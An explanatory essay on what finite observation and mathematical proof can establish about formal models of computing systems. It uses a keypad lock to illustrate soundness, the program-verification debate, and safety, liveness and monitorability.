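# What Finite Observation Can Establish About a Formal Model of a Computing System

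## What is a formal model of a computing system, and when is it accurate?

A formal model of a computing system is a mathematical object, usually built from states and rules for moving between them, that specifies which behaviours the system can show. Engineers write such models for processors, network protocols and control software so that they can reason exactly about them, for example to work out what follows any sequence of inputs or to prove that some dangerous state never arises. Whether the physical machine behaves as the model does is an empirical question, because it depends on the machine's silicon, wiring, software and surroundings. People investigate this by running the machine and observing it, and they have only ever observed finitely many runs, each of finite length.

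### The system, its program, its specification and its model

A door lock has a keypad with the digits 0 to 9 and is meant to open when someone has just pressed 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

The computing system is the physical lock, including its keypad, circuit board, battery and bolt, together with the software running on its chip. The program text is the code that a programmer wrote for that chip. The specification is a formal statement of what the lock must do, for instance that it opens after a digit exactly when the last three digits were 1, 2, 3. The formal model describes what the lock actually does. The same formal statement can be used as a specification or as a model.

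The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes a longer series of levels, from the customer's intention through specification, algorithm, source code and machine code to execution on hardware. Each level sets the standard of correctness for the levels below it, so a program can fail to meet its specification, and a chip can fail to execute the program correctly. Only execution is physical, and its correctness has to be tested because, as *A Simple Approach* points out, mathematics can prove properties only of a model, not of the device.

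The use of "model" and "specification" varies in the literature. People who check models algorithmically often call the model a "system specification" and the requirement a "property specification". Users of TLA+, a widely used modelling language, also call their models specifications.

### States, transitions, runs and traces

A state is everything about a system at one moment that can affect what it does next. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Leslie Lamport (2025) writes a state as an assignment of values to variables. He borrows from physics the condition that the future depends only on the present state, not on how the system reached it. A transition is a move from one state to the next. A run is one execution of the system, which is a sequence of transitions from some starting state.

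According to Lamport's *A High-Level View of TLA+*, we can define a formal model of a computing system with just a condition on the starting state and a relation that specifies which states may follow each state. The model permits every sequence of states that starts in a state satisfying the condition and follows the relation at each step.

The lock only has to track how much of the code somebody has just entered, so three states are enough. It starts in the state for no progress and outputs "open" or "closed" after each digit.

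| State before | Digit pressed | Output | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | 1 | closed | "1" entered |
| No progress | any other | closed | No progress |
| "1" entered | 1 | closed | "1" entered |
| "1" entered | 2 | closed | "1-2" entered |
| "1" entered | any other | closed | No progress |
| "1-2" entered | 3 | open | No progress |
| "1-2" entered | 1 | closed | "1" entered |
| "1-2" entered | any other | closed | No progress |

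A trace is the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs or states of a run. Someone who presses 1, 1, 2, 3 records the outputs closed, closed, closed, open. An engineer with a probe on the chip could also record the states. *Computation and State Machines* (2016) distinguishes between writing a computation as a sequence of actions and writing it as a sequence of pairs of states. The choice affects what a comparison can reveal. A chip that stores the last two digits in full has more than a hundred states, while the table has three, but someone in the corridor cannot tell them apart because both produce the same outputs for every sequence of digits.

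The model in the table is deterministic, which means it allows exactly one sequence of outputs for each sequence of inputs. A nondeterministic model allows several.

### When model and machine disagree

Suppose the real lock has an undocumented master code, so that it also opens whenever the last six digits pressed were 907856. Somebody presses those digits and the door opens, although the table predicts "closed". Either the lock or the table is at fault, but we can't tell which from the observation alone.

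In *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Edward Lee, an engineer who works on computers that control physical machinery, explains that a model's purpose determines whether the model or the thing is wrong when the two disagree. Scientists use models to understand and predict things, so if a planet strays from its calculated orbit, astronomers correct the calculation. Engineers often write the model first and then build the thing to match it, so a chip that departs from its circuit design is defective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Raymond Turner describes a specification as something people have given "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact.

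If the table is the manufacturer's design, the lock with the master code is defective. But if a security consultant drew the same table after watching a client's door, the table is wrong and the consultant has to redraw it. Lamport makes the same point about equations of motion, writing that "the math is agnostic" about whether they describe a planet's motion or prescribe it.

In computing, the model usually comes first and the machine is built to match it. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) describes this as a reversal of the order of scientific modelling, with practitioners reasoning about abstract models of artefacts that do not exist yet. But once a machine is finished, people can study it like any other object, especially if they did not build it. Turner grants that engineers also revise specifications when physics or cost rules them out, or when they misstate what the client wanted. If the building's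 owner had asked for a master code, for example, the fault would lie in the specification.

The distinction determines who has to repair what if the lock and the table don't match. It doesn't change the evidence, because the manufacturer and the consultant are both asking whether the two match, and the same runs bear on that question.

### What a model leaves out

The table leaves out the battery, the bolt's speed and the casing's colour. Lamport writes that "no model is a completely accurate description of a real system". Others have been harsher. In a preface quoted in *Paths Not Taken*, Alan Turing called one of his own models a simplification and an idealisation, "and consequently a falsification". The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith held that every act of conceptualising distorts its subject to some degree, and gave this as one reason to doubt that program verification can assure anybody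 that a system will work as intended.

In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin replies that Smith conflates two activities. One is describing something while leaving out some of its properties, which does not by itself make the description false. A person who counts five oranges in a bowl ignores their colour and taste, and the number is still exactly right. The other is using a separate object that resembles the real one in some respects, such as a scale aircraft in a wind tunnel. In that case, somebody has to establish that the resemblance covers airflow.

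The lock's table resembles both examples. It leaves out the casing, which is like counting oranges. It also shows the lock jumping from state to state, which is closer to the wind tunnel because no real circuit jumps. A point in a circuit that goes from 0 to 3.3 volts must pass through 1 volt on the way, as Lamport notes, and chip designers have to make it possible for everyone else to ignore the voltages in between. Treating the change as a jump is therefore a claim about the hardware, which can be wrong.

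A model is therefore accurate or inaccurate only about the quantities it represents. In Lamport's example, people sometimes treat a planet as a point mass to plan a spacecraft's flight, but that model is no good for forecasting the planet's weather. *Towards a fundamental theory of modeling discrete systems* (2025) says that an adequate description covers the aspects one wants to emphasise and hides the others. The choice of quantities therefore depends on the modeller's purpose, but the model's accuracy about the chosen quantities does not.

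Adding detail to a model does not guarantee a better fit. Lee's *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* gives the example of colliding rigid bodies. A more detailed model of the collision has to include deformation, damping and sound waves in the material, but their parameters are so uncertain that a much simpler model may predict the outcome as well or better.

A model can be wrong if it leaves out something that affects what it includes. Suppose the lock clears its memory after ten seconds without a key press. Pressing 1, 2, 3 quickly opens the door, but pausing for longer than ten seconds before the 3 does not. The same input sequence then gives two different outputs if the inputs are only digits, but each sequence gives one output if the inputs also include pauses. In *Determinism*, Lee (2021) concludes that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems,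 and that it depends on how one defines the inputs and the behaviour, which in turn requires defining an observer. The current table is wrong about such a lock. The consultant can add pauses to the inputs or let the model permit either output after 1, 2, 3.

Whether a device matches a model also depends on how people interpret the device's physical states. The same electronic gate computes "and" or "or" depending on which voltage range counts as "true". If people can choose the interpretation after the fact, they can make almost any physical system agree with almost any model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records this objection to accounts of correctness that require only some mapping between the system and the model. A fair comparison fixes in advance which physical events count as "1", "open" and "closed".

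### Kinds of accuracy

With the quantities and the reading fixed, let T(S) be the set of all traces the system can produce and T(M) the set of all traces the model allows.

- The model is sound if T(S) ⊆ T(M): whatever the system can do, the model permits.
- The model is precise if T(M) ⊆ T(S): whatever the model permits, the system can do.
- The model is equivalent to the system if both hold, so that T(S) = T(M).

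A model can be sound without being precise. Suppose a lock works exactly as the table describes, but the model merges "1 entered" and "1-2 entered" into a single state, "some progress". From that state, entering 3 may or may not open the door, because the model no longer records whether 2 has been entered. The model still permits everything the lock does, so it is sound. It also permits the door to open after 1, 3, which never happens, so it is not precise. *Discovering Empirical Theories of Modular Software Systems* (Angius and Stefaneas, 2016) describes this as a common way for a model to go wrong: one state in the model stands for several in the machine, and the model acquires paths that match no real execution. Splitting "some progress" back into the two original states removes the false path.

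The most permissive model allows either output after any digit. It is sound for every lock of this type, but it is useless because it rules nothing out. The opposite extreme is a list of the traces recorded so far. This list is precise because the lock can produce every trace on it, but it is not sound because the lock can also produce many others.

If a sound model permits no trace in which the door opens without a code, the real door never opens without one. If a precise model permits such a trace, the real door can open without a code, and somebody can reproduce the fault.

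When model and system are both deterministic and accept every digit at every moment, the two properties are equivalent. Each has exactly one trace per input sequence, so if one set of traces contains the other, the sets are equal. Neither property holds between the table and the lock with the master code, because the lock can produce 907856 with a final "open", which the table forbids, and cannot produce it with a final "closed", which the table permits.

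Exact agreement is too strict a requirement for continuous quantities. A model is approximately accurate if, for the same inputs, its outputs stay within a stated error of the system's, such as one millimetre for the position of a bolt. Without a stated error bound, the claim can't be tested. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) addresses this problem in industry, where engineers write increasingly detailed models and need to know how close each is to the next, and how close the last is to the built system.

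A probabilistic model is accurate if its probabilities match the system's within a stated margin. Lee stresses that nondeterminism concerns what can happen, while probability concerns how likely it is. His example is a stray alpha particle that flips a bit in memory. A nondeterministic model in which memory may change arbitrarily between any two operations allows for the particle, but it also allows for so much else that it is useless. A model that gives each bit a very small chance of flipping can be informative. The modeller can often choose whether to use a probabilistic model or a deterministic one. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) builds both for a single system, two planets treated as point masses.

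A deterministic model can also be accurate in a probabilistic sense, if it is right in all but a stated share of runs. That share depends on which inputs people supply. The table is wrong about the lock with the master code once in a million tries when someone presses six random digits on a freshly started lock, but every time when a burglar who has been told the code enters it.

### Watching the lock

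Suppose, finally, that the consultant cannot open the casing and can observe only the digits entered and the lock's outputs. For a year she records every key press at the office door and what the bolt did, and every output agrees with the table.

The table covers far more than the year she watched. Angius and Stefaneas describe a model of this kind as a hypothesis about all potential executions of a system, including those that never end, whereas tests supply finite segments of some of them. A lock with the master code 907856 needs eight states instead of three, because it must also track progress through the code. If nobody pressed those six digits in a row that year, both locks would have left the same record, so the record can't distinguish the three-state model from the eight-state one.

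## Can a mathematical proof replace observation of the machine?

The lock's manufacturer, unlike the consultant, has the program text, so its programmers can try program verification, which means proving by logic alone that a program meets its specification. According to McCarthy's *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), Alan Turing (in 1948) and John von Neumann each showed how to do this for a small program. Their method was to attach statements to points in the program and prove that each statement holds whenever execution reaches that point. Robert Floyd later put the method in general form.

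This proof assumes that the lock's program follows the three-state table. From every state, pressing 1 leads to the state "1" entered, and no other digit leads there, so the lock is in that state exactly when the last digit was 1. The lock reaches "1-2" entered only when somebody presses 2 in the state "1" entered, which means exactly when the last two digits were 1, 2. It opens only when somebody presses 3 in the state "1-2" entered, so it opens exactly when the last three digits were 1, 2, 3.

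This argument covers digit sequences of every length, which the consultant could not observe in a lifetime. It also rules out a master code in the program, but not one that the chip's maker built into the circuit. In 1979, a long and bad-tempered dispute began over how much a proof of this kind tells anyone about a working machine.

### Who checks the proof?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, started from the premise that a written proof alone does little to make mathematicians confident of a theorem. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it. An American and a Japanese group once announced contradictory results about the same topological object and exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group's proof then supported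 the American result. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read it, referee it, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work.

De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs about programs get none of this attention because they are long and shallow. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof that nobody will read. Programs also keep changing, and a proof about one version may not hold for another that differs by a single line. They concluded that verification was "bound to fail" as a way of increasing confidence in software, and predicted that no verifier would ever pass a real-life program. An earlier version of *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* ended with the milder hope that widely reused components might attract the scrutiny that single programs do not.

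The prediction has not held up. Paulson reports in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that seL4, an operating system kernel, has a proof that covers all its functions. A kernel is the core program that controls what other software can do with the hardware. Computers can also do the checking that bores human readers. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise suggested in 1989 that automated checking might weed out faulty proofs, and added that in his limited experience program proofs rarely needed much ingenuity. People still have to trust the checking program, but many projects can use the same one, so its users have many chances to find its faults.

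Two of the objections concern the specification, and better checking does not answer them. A requirement starts as something people want, and somebody has to turn it into a formal statement. No proof can cover that step because its starting point is informal. *Letter to the Editor* (1979), by a developer with ten years' experience of statistical and econometric software, sided with the authors. He distinguished errors in programs from errors in specifications, and could not recall a case in which a correctness proof would have been useful. That is one person's recollection, from a time when hardly anyone had tried such a proof on working software.

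The other objection is that a proof has value only if people derive the program and the specification independently. In practice, when the two disagree, programmers change one of them in the light of the other. This seems too strong to me as an objection to the proof itself

A mathematical proof establishes that the program and specification agree, regardless of how they came to agree. But how they came to agree can weaken the inference that the specification is what the client wanted.

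### The model and the world

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had detected its own signals reflected from the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) saw no reason to think that a correctness proof could have prevented the false alarm.

Smith argued that designers think about the world through a model that leaves most of it out, and that they write both the specification and the program in the model's terms. A proof then compares the program with the specification, so it can establish only that two descriptions agree. He proposed calling this "relative consistency" instead of correctness. Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to a model, but he saw no theory of how the model relates to the world, and the fault at Thule was in that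 second relation.

He also showed how a proof can succeed while the program is useless. Suppose the specification asks for two numbers A and B with A × B = C. A program that always returns 1 and C, such as 1 and 14 when C is 14, meets this specification. If the programmer adds that neither number may be 1, the program can still answer −1 and −14. A single trial run reveals the problem in each case.

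Smith argued that simulation tests a program against the model but does not test the model itself, because a simulated radar station contains only what its programmers thought of. He observed that people usually accept a program because it has worked reliably in its intended setting, and he regarded a proof as at best added insurance. He was therefore worried about the planned American missile defence system, which would need an estimated ten million lines of code and could not be tried out under real conditions.

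A mathematical proof doesn't establish that the model fits the machine, but people can still learn about the fit by observing the machine. The Thule station had only recently come into service when the moon revealed the error. An engineer who had tracked a moonrise beforehand would also have found it, but the harder problem is thinking of that test.

### Fetzer's argument, premise by premise

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which are causal models of those structures. A program makes something happen when a computer runs it. Fetzer argued that deduction can establish facts about algorithms, but that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is impossible even in theory.

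William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, three of his critics, reduced the argument to three steps, which Barwise reports roughly as follows:

1. The purpose of program verification is to provide a mathematical method for guaranteeing how a program performs.
2. Such a method is possible for algorithms, which no machine can execute, but not for programs, which a machine can.
3. People therefore have little to gain, and much to lose, from trying to guarantee the reliability of programs.

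Fetzer accepted the summary as reasonable, provided that the first step describes what the advocates of verification believe and not what he believes.

Advocates of program verification denied believing that a proof could give an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware. In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues (1989) accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, since he had cited nobody who claimed such a guarantee. They also called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". In his published reply, Fetzer named the computer scientists Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra as holding the view, though not in those words.

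Hoare's statements are less clear-cut than either side suggested. Rapaport (2012) collects several of them in *Can Programs Be Verified?*. In one, Hoare says that if people had established the correctness of the program, the compiler and the hardware with mathematical certainty, they could predict the program's results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". He therefore allows for electronic failure, but he treats the correctness of the hardware as something mathematics could establish, which Fetzer disputes.

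In another sentence, Hoare calls programming an exact science because one can deduce the consequences of running a program "in any given environment" from its text. Barwise omitted those four words when he quoted the sentence, and the mathematician Richard Dudley objected. Barwise answered that "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer is right under the first reading, but under the second a proof is possible, and its usefulness depends on how accurate the description is.

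The second step matters most for this question. Ladkin (2019) offers a counterexample in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", a proof with a single inference shows that the program, as it executes on real hardware, meets it.

The lock's specification could be "after each digit, the door opens or it does not". We can prove that the physical lock meets this specification without observing it, so it is false that nobody can ever prove anything about a running program. But a lock with a master code also meets it, and so does one that somebody has hit with a hammer. The example therefore does not refute the narrower claim that engineers care about, which concerns specifications that a faulty machine would violate.

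Bevier, Smith and Young answered the second step differently. According to Barwise, they argued that the gap between a physical logic gate and the Boolean function that describes it is too small to matter, and that denying any useful relation between the two would make physical science impossible. They regarded verification as a physical science aimed at accurate predictions. In taking this view they gave up certainty about the machine, so their position is closer to Fetzer's than the tone of their reply suggests.

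On the third step, Fetzer denied in his reply that he considered verification useless. He argued that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. Barwise rejected the pessimism and called verification an effective way of getting more reliable programs. Paulson, who signed one of the critical letters in 1989, still finds Fetzer's argument valid only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. He remarks that E = mc² is also a mathematical theorem and has dramatic effects in the real world. But physicists trust that equation because experiments agree with it, so the example does not show that a theorem can be applied to the world without evidence.

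### A guarantee with conditions

Barwise argues that a theorem about a model applies to the thing modelled if the model fits it closely enough. Usually people can't prove that it fits, so they rely on evidence, mostly the model's record of successful predictions. He called confusing the model with the thing modelled the "Fallacy of Identification", and found it on both sides of the debate.

One can write this as a conditional. Let S be the claim that the machine meets its specification, and let A₁ to Aₙ be the assumptions that connect the program text to the machine. The proof establishes

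A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → S.

For the lock, A₁ might be that the compiler translated the program faithfully, A₂ that the chip carries out each instruction as its manual describes, and A₃ that the keypad reports the digit pressed. If all three are true, the lock opens exactly when it should. If somebody sees it open after 907856, at least one of them is false, assuming the proof contains no mistake.

The same reasoning works with probabilities. S can be false only if some assumption is false, so

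P(S is false) ≤ P(A₁ is false) + … + P(Aₙ is false).

If an engineer estimates that each of the three assumptions has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, she can put the chance that the lock violates its specification at no more than three in a thousand, whether or not the assumptions are independent. If she also doubts the proof, she has to add the chance that it is wrong. The bound follows from logic, but the estimates used in it depend on what people know about compilers, chips and keypads.

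Fetzer's thesis is right that every proof of an informative claim about a physical machine needs at least one empirical premise. Suppose that some possible malfunction would make S false. A proof of S that used only logic and mathematics, and assumed nothing about the particular machine, would apply equally to a machine with that malfunction and would prove something false. So no such proof exists. The thesis does not prevent people from proving that the premises imply S, or from testing the premises.

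Barwise argues that if a proof's assumptions are nearly true, its conclusions will be nearly true as well, provided the world is "continuous enough". Software often does not meet this condition. De Millo and colleagues had pointed out that changing a single bit can wreck a program, while large changes sometimes make no visible difference. A chip that mishandles one instruction in one rare state almost matches its manual, but that error may still let an intruder in. An assumption about a digital machine therefore has to be exactly true in the respects that the proof uses, or come with a stated limit on how often it fails.

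The same discontinuity makes testing a poor substitute for proof. A driver who has taken a car round the block can guess how it will handle a steep hill. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but may explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. Nobody would think to test that case, but a proof about the program covers every case that the model can represent.

### Where verified systems still need testing

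If the conditional account is right, the failures of a verified system should come from its assumptions, its specification, or parts the proof leaves out. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, who works on seL4, what is left to test in a kernel with a complete proof, and Klein listed five items.

| What the seL4 developers still test | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|
| Code in the kernel that the proof takes as an assumption | Whether that code behaves as assumed |
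| Configurations of the kernel without a proof | Whether they behave like the verified ones |
| Verified code, to confirm for instance that its programming interface is the intended one | Whether the specification matches what people wanted |
| Performance and other properties that involve time | Whether the kernel is fast enough on real hardware |
| The kernel together with various libraries and frameworks | Whether other software works with it |

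The third row is the most telling because it concerns code that already has a proof. The developers still run the code to check whether they proved the right thing, which is the informal step that De Millo and colleagues said no proof could cover.

Klein also mentioned a study of C compilers, the programs that translate C into machine instructions. The study found bugs in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, but they were in parts that the proof did not cover. According to Paulson, the evidence suggests that people do not find bugs in verified code.

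That is a strong conclusion to draw from just one kernel and one compiler. A search that finds nothing in the verified parts is also a finite set of observations, and its weight depends on how hard the searchers looked there. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the proofs are sound, and it helps testers decide where to spend their time.

For many systems, the weakest assumption is about the environment rather than the computer. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most models in applied mathematics because people built the machines and know how they work. But an air traffic control system also needs a model of the aircraft, the weather and the people at the screens. He wrote that many faults users call bugs arise because the designers did not anticipate a situation or a use. He therefore distinguished the correctness of a program from the correctness of the whole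 computer system, and thought a proof that the whole system is correct could be no more reliable than its model of the environment.

With a proof, the manufacturer thus has to test a list of assumptions instead of the program's behaviour. This is often better, because the manufacturer no longer has to consider each sequence of digits that somebody might enter, and what it learns about the compiler and the chip applies to every other product that uses them. A written list also gives critics specific assumptions to challenge, although it can omit one that nobody noticed, as the designers at Thule failed to account for the moon.

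A proof's assumptions can be at least as hard to establish as the original claim. "The chip carries out each instruction as its manual describes" covers every instruction in every state the chip can reach, for as long as the lock is on the door. No engineer can test all of these cases, and experimenters have observed real processors doing things that their formal models forbid.

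## Which claims can a finite run confirm or refute?

A single forbidden result refutes the claim that a chip always does what its manual describes, but no number of permitted results can confirm it. A single run can confirm some other claims, but no run can refute them. Finite observation can neither confirm nor refute a third group of claims. Logicians and computer scientists have worked out exactly which claims belong to each group.

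### Good and bad prefixes

The theory treats a complete run as an infinite sequence of steps. The lock never stops in the model, because its table gives a next state for every digit. The encyclopedia article *Safety and liveness properties* explains that if a program does stop, theorists usually repeat its last state forever. An observer sees only the beginning of a run, which theorists call a prefix.

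A property is a set of infinite runs, and a run has the property if it belongs to that set. For example, "the door never opens" is the set of all infinite runs in which the door stays closed. Let P be a property and u a finite record of the first steps of a run.

- u is a bad prefix for P if no infinite continuation of u belongs to P.
- u is a good prefix for P if every infinite continuation of u belongs to P.

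A bad prefix refutes P for this run, and a good prefix confirms it. The observer can stop watching after either one, because no later event can change the answer. Any other prefix leaves P undecided.

For "the door eventually opens", every record that contains an opening is a good prefix, and no record is a bad prefix. For Ladkin's trivial specification, that the door opens or does not open after each digit, even the empty record is a good prefix. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) discusses a less obvious case, which for the lock would be the claim "someone eventually presses 1, or someone eventually presses a different digit". The whole claim is certain before anyone touches the keypad, but neither half is, so a tester who checked the halves separately would wait unnecessarily for an answer.

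### Safety, co-safety and liveness

Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, sets out the standard definitions.

- P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a bad prefix.
- P is a co-safety property if every run that satisfies P has a good prefix.
- P is a liveness property if P has no bad prefixes at all.

Informally, a safety property is a claim that something bad never happens, and a liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the formal definition of liveness in *Defining Liveness* and argued that it captures this intuition.

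"The door never opens without the code" is a safety property because an observer can see any opening that violates it. "The door eventually opens" is a co-safety property because seeing the door open confirms it. It is also a liveness property because a door that has stayed shut so far could still open later.

Many ordinary requirements belong to none of the three groups. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system in which failure never occurs and success eventually comes. A similar claim about the lock is "the door never opens without the code, and it does eventually open". An opening without the code refutes this claim, so the claim is not a liveness property. A door that stays shut forever also violates it, but no finite part of that run is a bad prefix, so the claim is not a safety property either. It also has no good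 prefixes, because an opening without the code could always follow.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the last example, each half of the sentence states one of the two. Lecture slides on their paper, also titled *Defining Liveness*, give the total correctness of a program as another example. It combines the safety property that the program never stops with a wrong answer and the liveness property that it does stop.

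For the general proof, let P̄ be the set of all runs with no bad prefix for P. This set contains P, and it is a safety property because every run outside it has a bad prefix. Let L be the set of all runs that are in P or outside P̄. A run in both P̄ and L must be in P, so P = P̄ ∩ L.

It remains to show that L is a liveness property. Take any finite record u. If some continuation of u belongs to P, that continuation belongs to L. If none does, then u is a bad prefix for P, so all its continuations lie outside P̄ and therefore belong to L. Either way u has a continuation in L, so u is not a bad prefix for L.

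The theorem implies that an observer can refute P only by refuting its safety part P̄. For example, someone who runs a program can see it give a wrong answer, but however long she waits, she can't establish that it will never stop.

### Closed, open and dense sets

Alpern and Schneider also described these groups using topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with nearness. Two runs are near each other if they agree for a long time. If they agree on exactly their first n steps, one can define their distance as 2⁻ⁿ, so runs that first differ at the eleventh step are 1/1024 apart. An observer who has recorded ten steps knows the true run to within 1/1024.

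| Kind of set | Kind of property | Meaning for an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Safety | Whenever the claim is false, some finite record refutes it |
| Open | Co-safety | Whenever the claim is true, some finite record confirms it |
| Dense | Liveness | Every finite record leaves it possible that the claim is true |

A set can be both closed and open. "The first digit that anyone presses is 1" is an example, because one key press confirms or refutes it.

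That example assumes that somebody will press a key. Aceto and colleagues study systems whose runs may either end or go on forever. If the battery dies before anyone touches the keypad, there is no first digit and the claim is false, but an observer who has seen nothing so far cannot tell whether a press is still to come. They prove that, when runs may end without warning, a monitor can detect every violation and every satisfaction of a claim only if the claim is trivially true or trivially false.

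### Claims that no observation can settle

Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks asked when it is still worth watching a system. According to Aceto and colleagues, they called a property monitorable with respect to a record s if some finite continuation of s is a good or a bad prefix. An observer who has recorded s might then still reach an answer by continuing to watch.

Other researchers turned this into two definitions for properties alone. Most call a property monitorable if the condition holds for every record s. Others require it for at least one record, which Aceto and colleagues think is closer to what Pnueli and Zaks meant. The claim "the first digit is 1, or the door opens infinitely often" meets only the second definition. A first digit of 1 confirms the claim, but if the first digit is 4, its truth depends on whether the door opens infinitely often, which no further observation can settle.

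No finite record can confirm or refute the claim that a door opens infinitely often. After a year in which the door opened 4,000 times, the claim is still true if people keep opening it every day and false if it never opens again. The record is therefore neither a good nor a bad prefix. The same argument applies to every longer record, so "infinitely often" is not monitorable under either definition.

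For a similar reason, a finite run can neither confirm nor refute "every request is eventually answered", one of the most common requirements in the field. After any finite record, the system could answer every pending and future request, or it could receive one more request and never answer it.

Every safety property is monitorable in the stricter sense. If some continuation of a record s violates the property, then some finite extension of s is a bad prefix. If no continuation violates it, then s is already a good prefix. The same argument applies to co-safety properties, with satisfaction and violation swapped.

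Bauer proved that an algorithm can decide in advance whether a claim is worth monitoring, if the claim is written in linear temporal logic, a standard notation for claims about runs. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, so a quick check of the formula's form is unlikely to be enough. Deciding whether a formula expresses a safety property is just as hard.

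Some monitors avoid the problem by giving provisional answers, such as "currently true" and "currently false", which later events can reverse. These monitors can report something about every claim, but Amjad and colleagues point out that the provisional answers come with no guarantee.

### Four claims about the lock

The definitions so far concern one run, but people who buy a lock want to know about all of its runs, or about what it can do. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) gives a more general account that covers such claims. It starts with the set of all possibilities that the investigator takes seriously, and each observation rules some of them out. A claim is verifiable if some method never accepts it when it is false and always eventually accepts it when it is true. It is refutable if its negation is verifiable. The paper proves that a claim is verifiable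 exactly when it is an open set of possibilities. For example, someone watching an unknown program can verify that it will halt, by seeing it halt, but cannot verify that it will run forever.

The possibilities here are all the locks that might be on the door, and each observation is a finite run. The following shows which of four claims about the lock such runs can confirm or refute.

| Claim | Can finite runs refute it? | Can finite runs confirm it? |
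|---|---|---|
| The lock never opens without 1-2-3 | Yes, one run can | No |
| The lock can be opened by 1-2-3 | No, if it may be nondeterministic | Yes, one run can |
| After an error, the lock always accepts input again eventually | No | No |
| After an error, the lock always accepts input again within five seconds | Yes, with a trusted clock | No |

The claim that the lock never opens without 1-2-3 covers every run, so a single opening after other digits refutes it, provided the observer's record is complete. If she starts recording just after someone has pressed 1, she will see the door open after 2, 3 and may conclude that the lock is faulty. She may make the same mistake if the recorder misses a key press.

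The claim that 1-2-3 can open the lock requires only that some run of 1-2-3 opens it. Seeing this happen once confirms the claim, whatever happens in later runs. A failed attempt doesn't refute it, because another attempt may succeed. But if the tester knows that the lock is deterministic, a single failure from a fresh start shows that 1-2-3 never opens a freshly started lock.

The claim that the lock eventually recovers from every error has the same form as the claim that every request is eventually answered. If the lock freezes after an error, an observer who has waited an hour cannot rule out that it will recover in the next minute. If it does recover, she has confirmed the claim for that error but not for later ones.

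A time limit makes this claim refutable, because the clock reading becomes part of the recorded state. A bad prefix is then a record in which the clock advances more than five seconds after an error without the lock accepting input. A clock that runs at double speed would make a recovery after three seconds look like a violation, and one that runs slowly would hide real violations. If the clock stops before the five seconds have passed, no finite record can refute the claim, just as when it said only "eventually".

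The time limit also changes the claim. A lock that always recovers after six seconds violates the five-second limit but satisfies the version without a limit. This is rarely a loss in practice, because knowing only that a lock will eventually respond is of little use to someone waiting at the door.

### Soundness and precision

One can sort claims about a model's accuracy in the same way. T(S) is again the set of traces the system can produce, and T(M) is the set the model permits, but the traces are now complete and infinite.

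Suppose a tester records a finite trace u, and no trace in T(M) begins with u. The system's actual trace begins with u, so it belongs to T(S) but not to T(M), and the model is not sound. One run in which the door opens after 907856 is enough to show that the three-state table is not sound.

If T(M) is a closed set, finite runs can expose every failure of soundness, because every trace outside T(M) has a finite beginning that no trace in T(M) shares. When traces record complete states, T(M) is closed for any model that consists only of a starting condition and a next-state relation, since a forbidden sequence must either violate the starting condition or contain a step that the relation doesn't allow. When traces record only inputs and outputs, T(M) is still closed for such a model if it has finitely many states, as the lock's table does.

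A hidden choice among infinitely many values can break the condition. In one such model, the lock picks a hidden whole number when switched on and opens after that many key presses. The model permits any finite number of "closed" outputs but forbids an endless sequence of them. A real lock that never opens therefore violates the model, but no finite trace can reveal the violation.

A modeller can also break the condition deliberately by adding a liveness requirement. In the automata that Bauer studies, a run is permitted only if it visits certain marked states infinitely often. To get the closure of the model's set of runs, one removes the states from which no permitted run can continue and marks all the remaining states. Finite runs can test only this closure, not the requirement about infinite visits.

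Finite runs cannot confirm soundness, except for a model that permits everything, because the lock may have a code that nobody has entered yet.

Precision is harder to test, because the real system must be able to produce every behaviour that the model permits. For example, the "some progress" model permits the door to open after 1, 3. Suppose a tester enters 1, 3 a thousand times and the door stays shut. If she knows that the lock is deterministic and restarts it before each attempt, the first failure refutes precision. But a thousand failures do not refute it if the lock may be nondeterministic, because the next attempt might succeed.

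Precision is hard to confirm for a different reason. Each witness permanently confirms that the system can produce one finite trace, but a model that accepts unlimited input permits infinitely many finite traces. For the original table, a tester would have to enter ten billion sequences to get a witness for every ten-digit trace, and she still wouldn't know how the system handles an eleventh digit.

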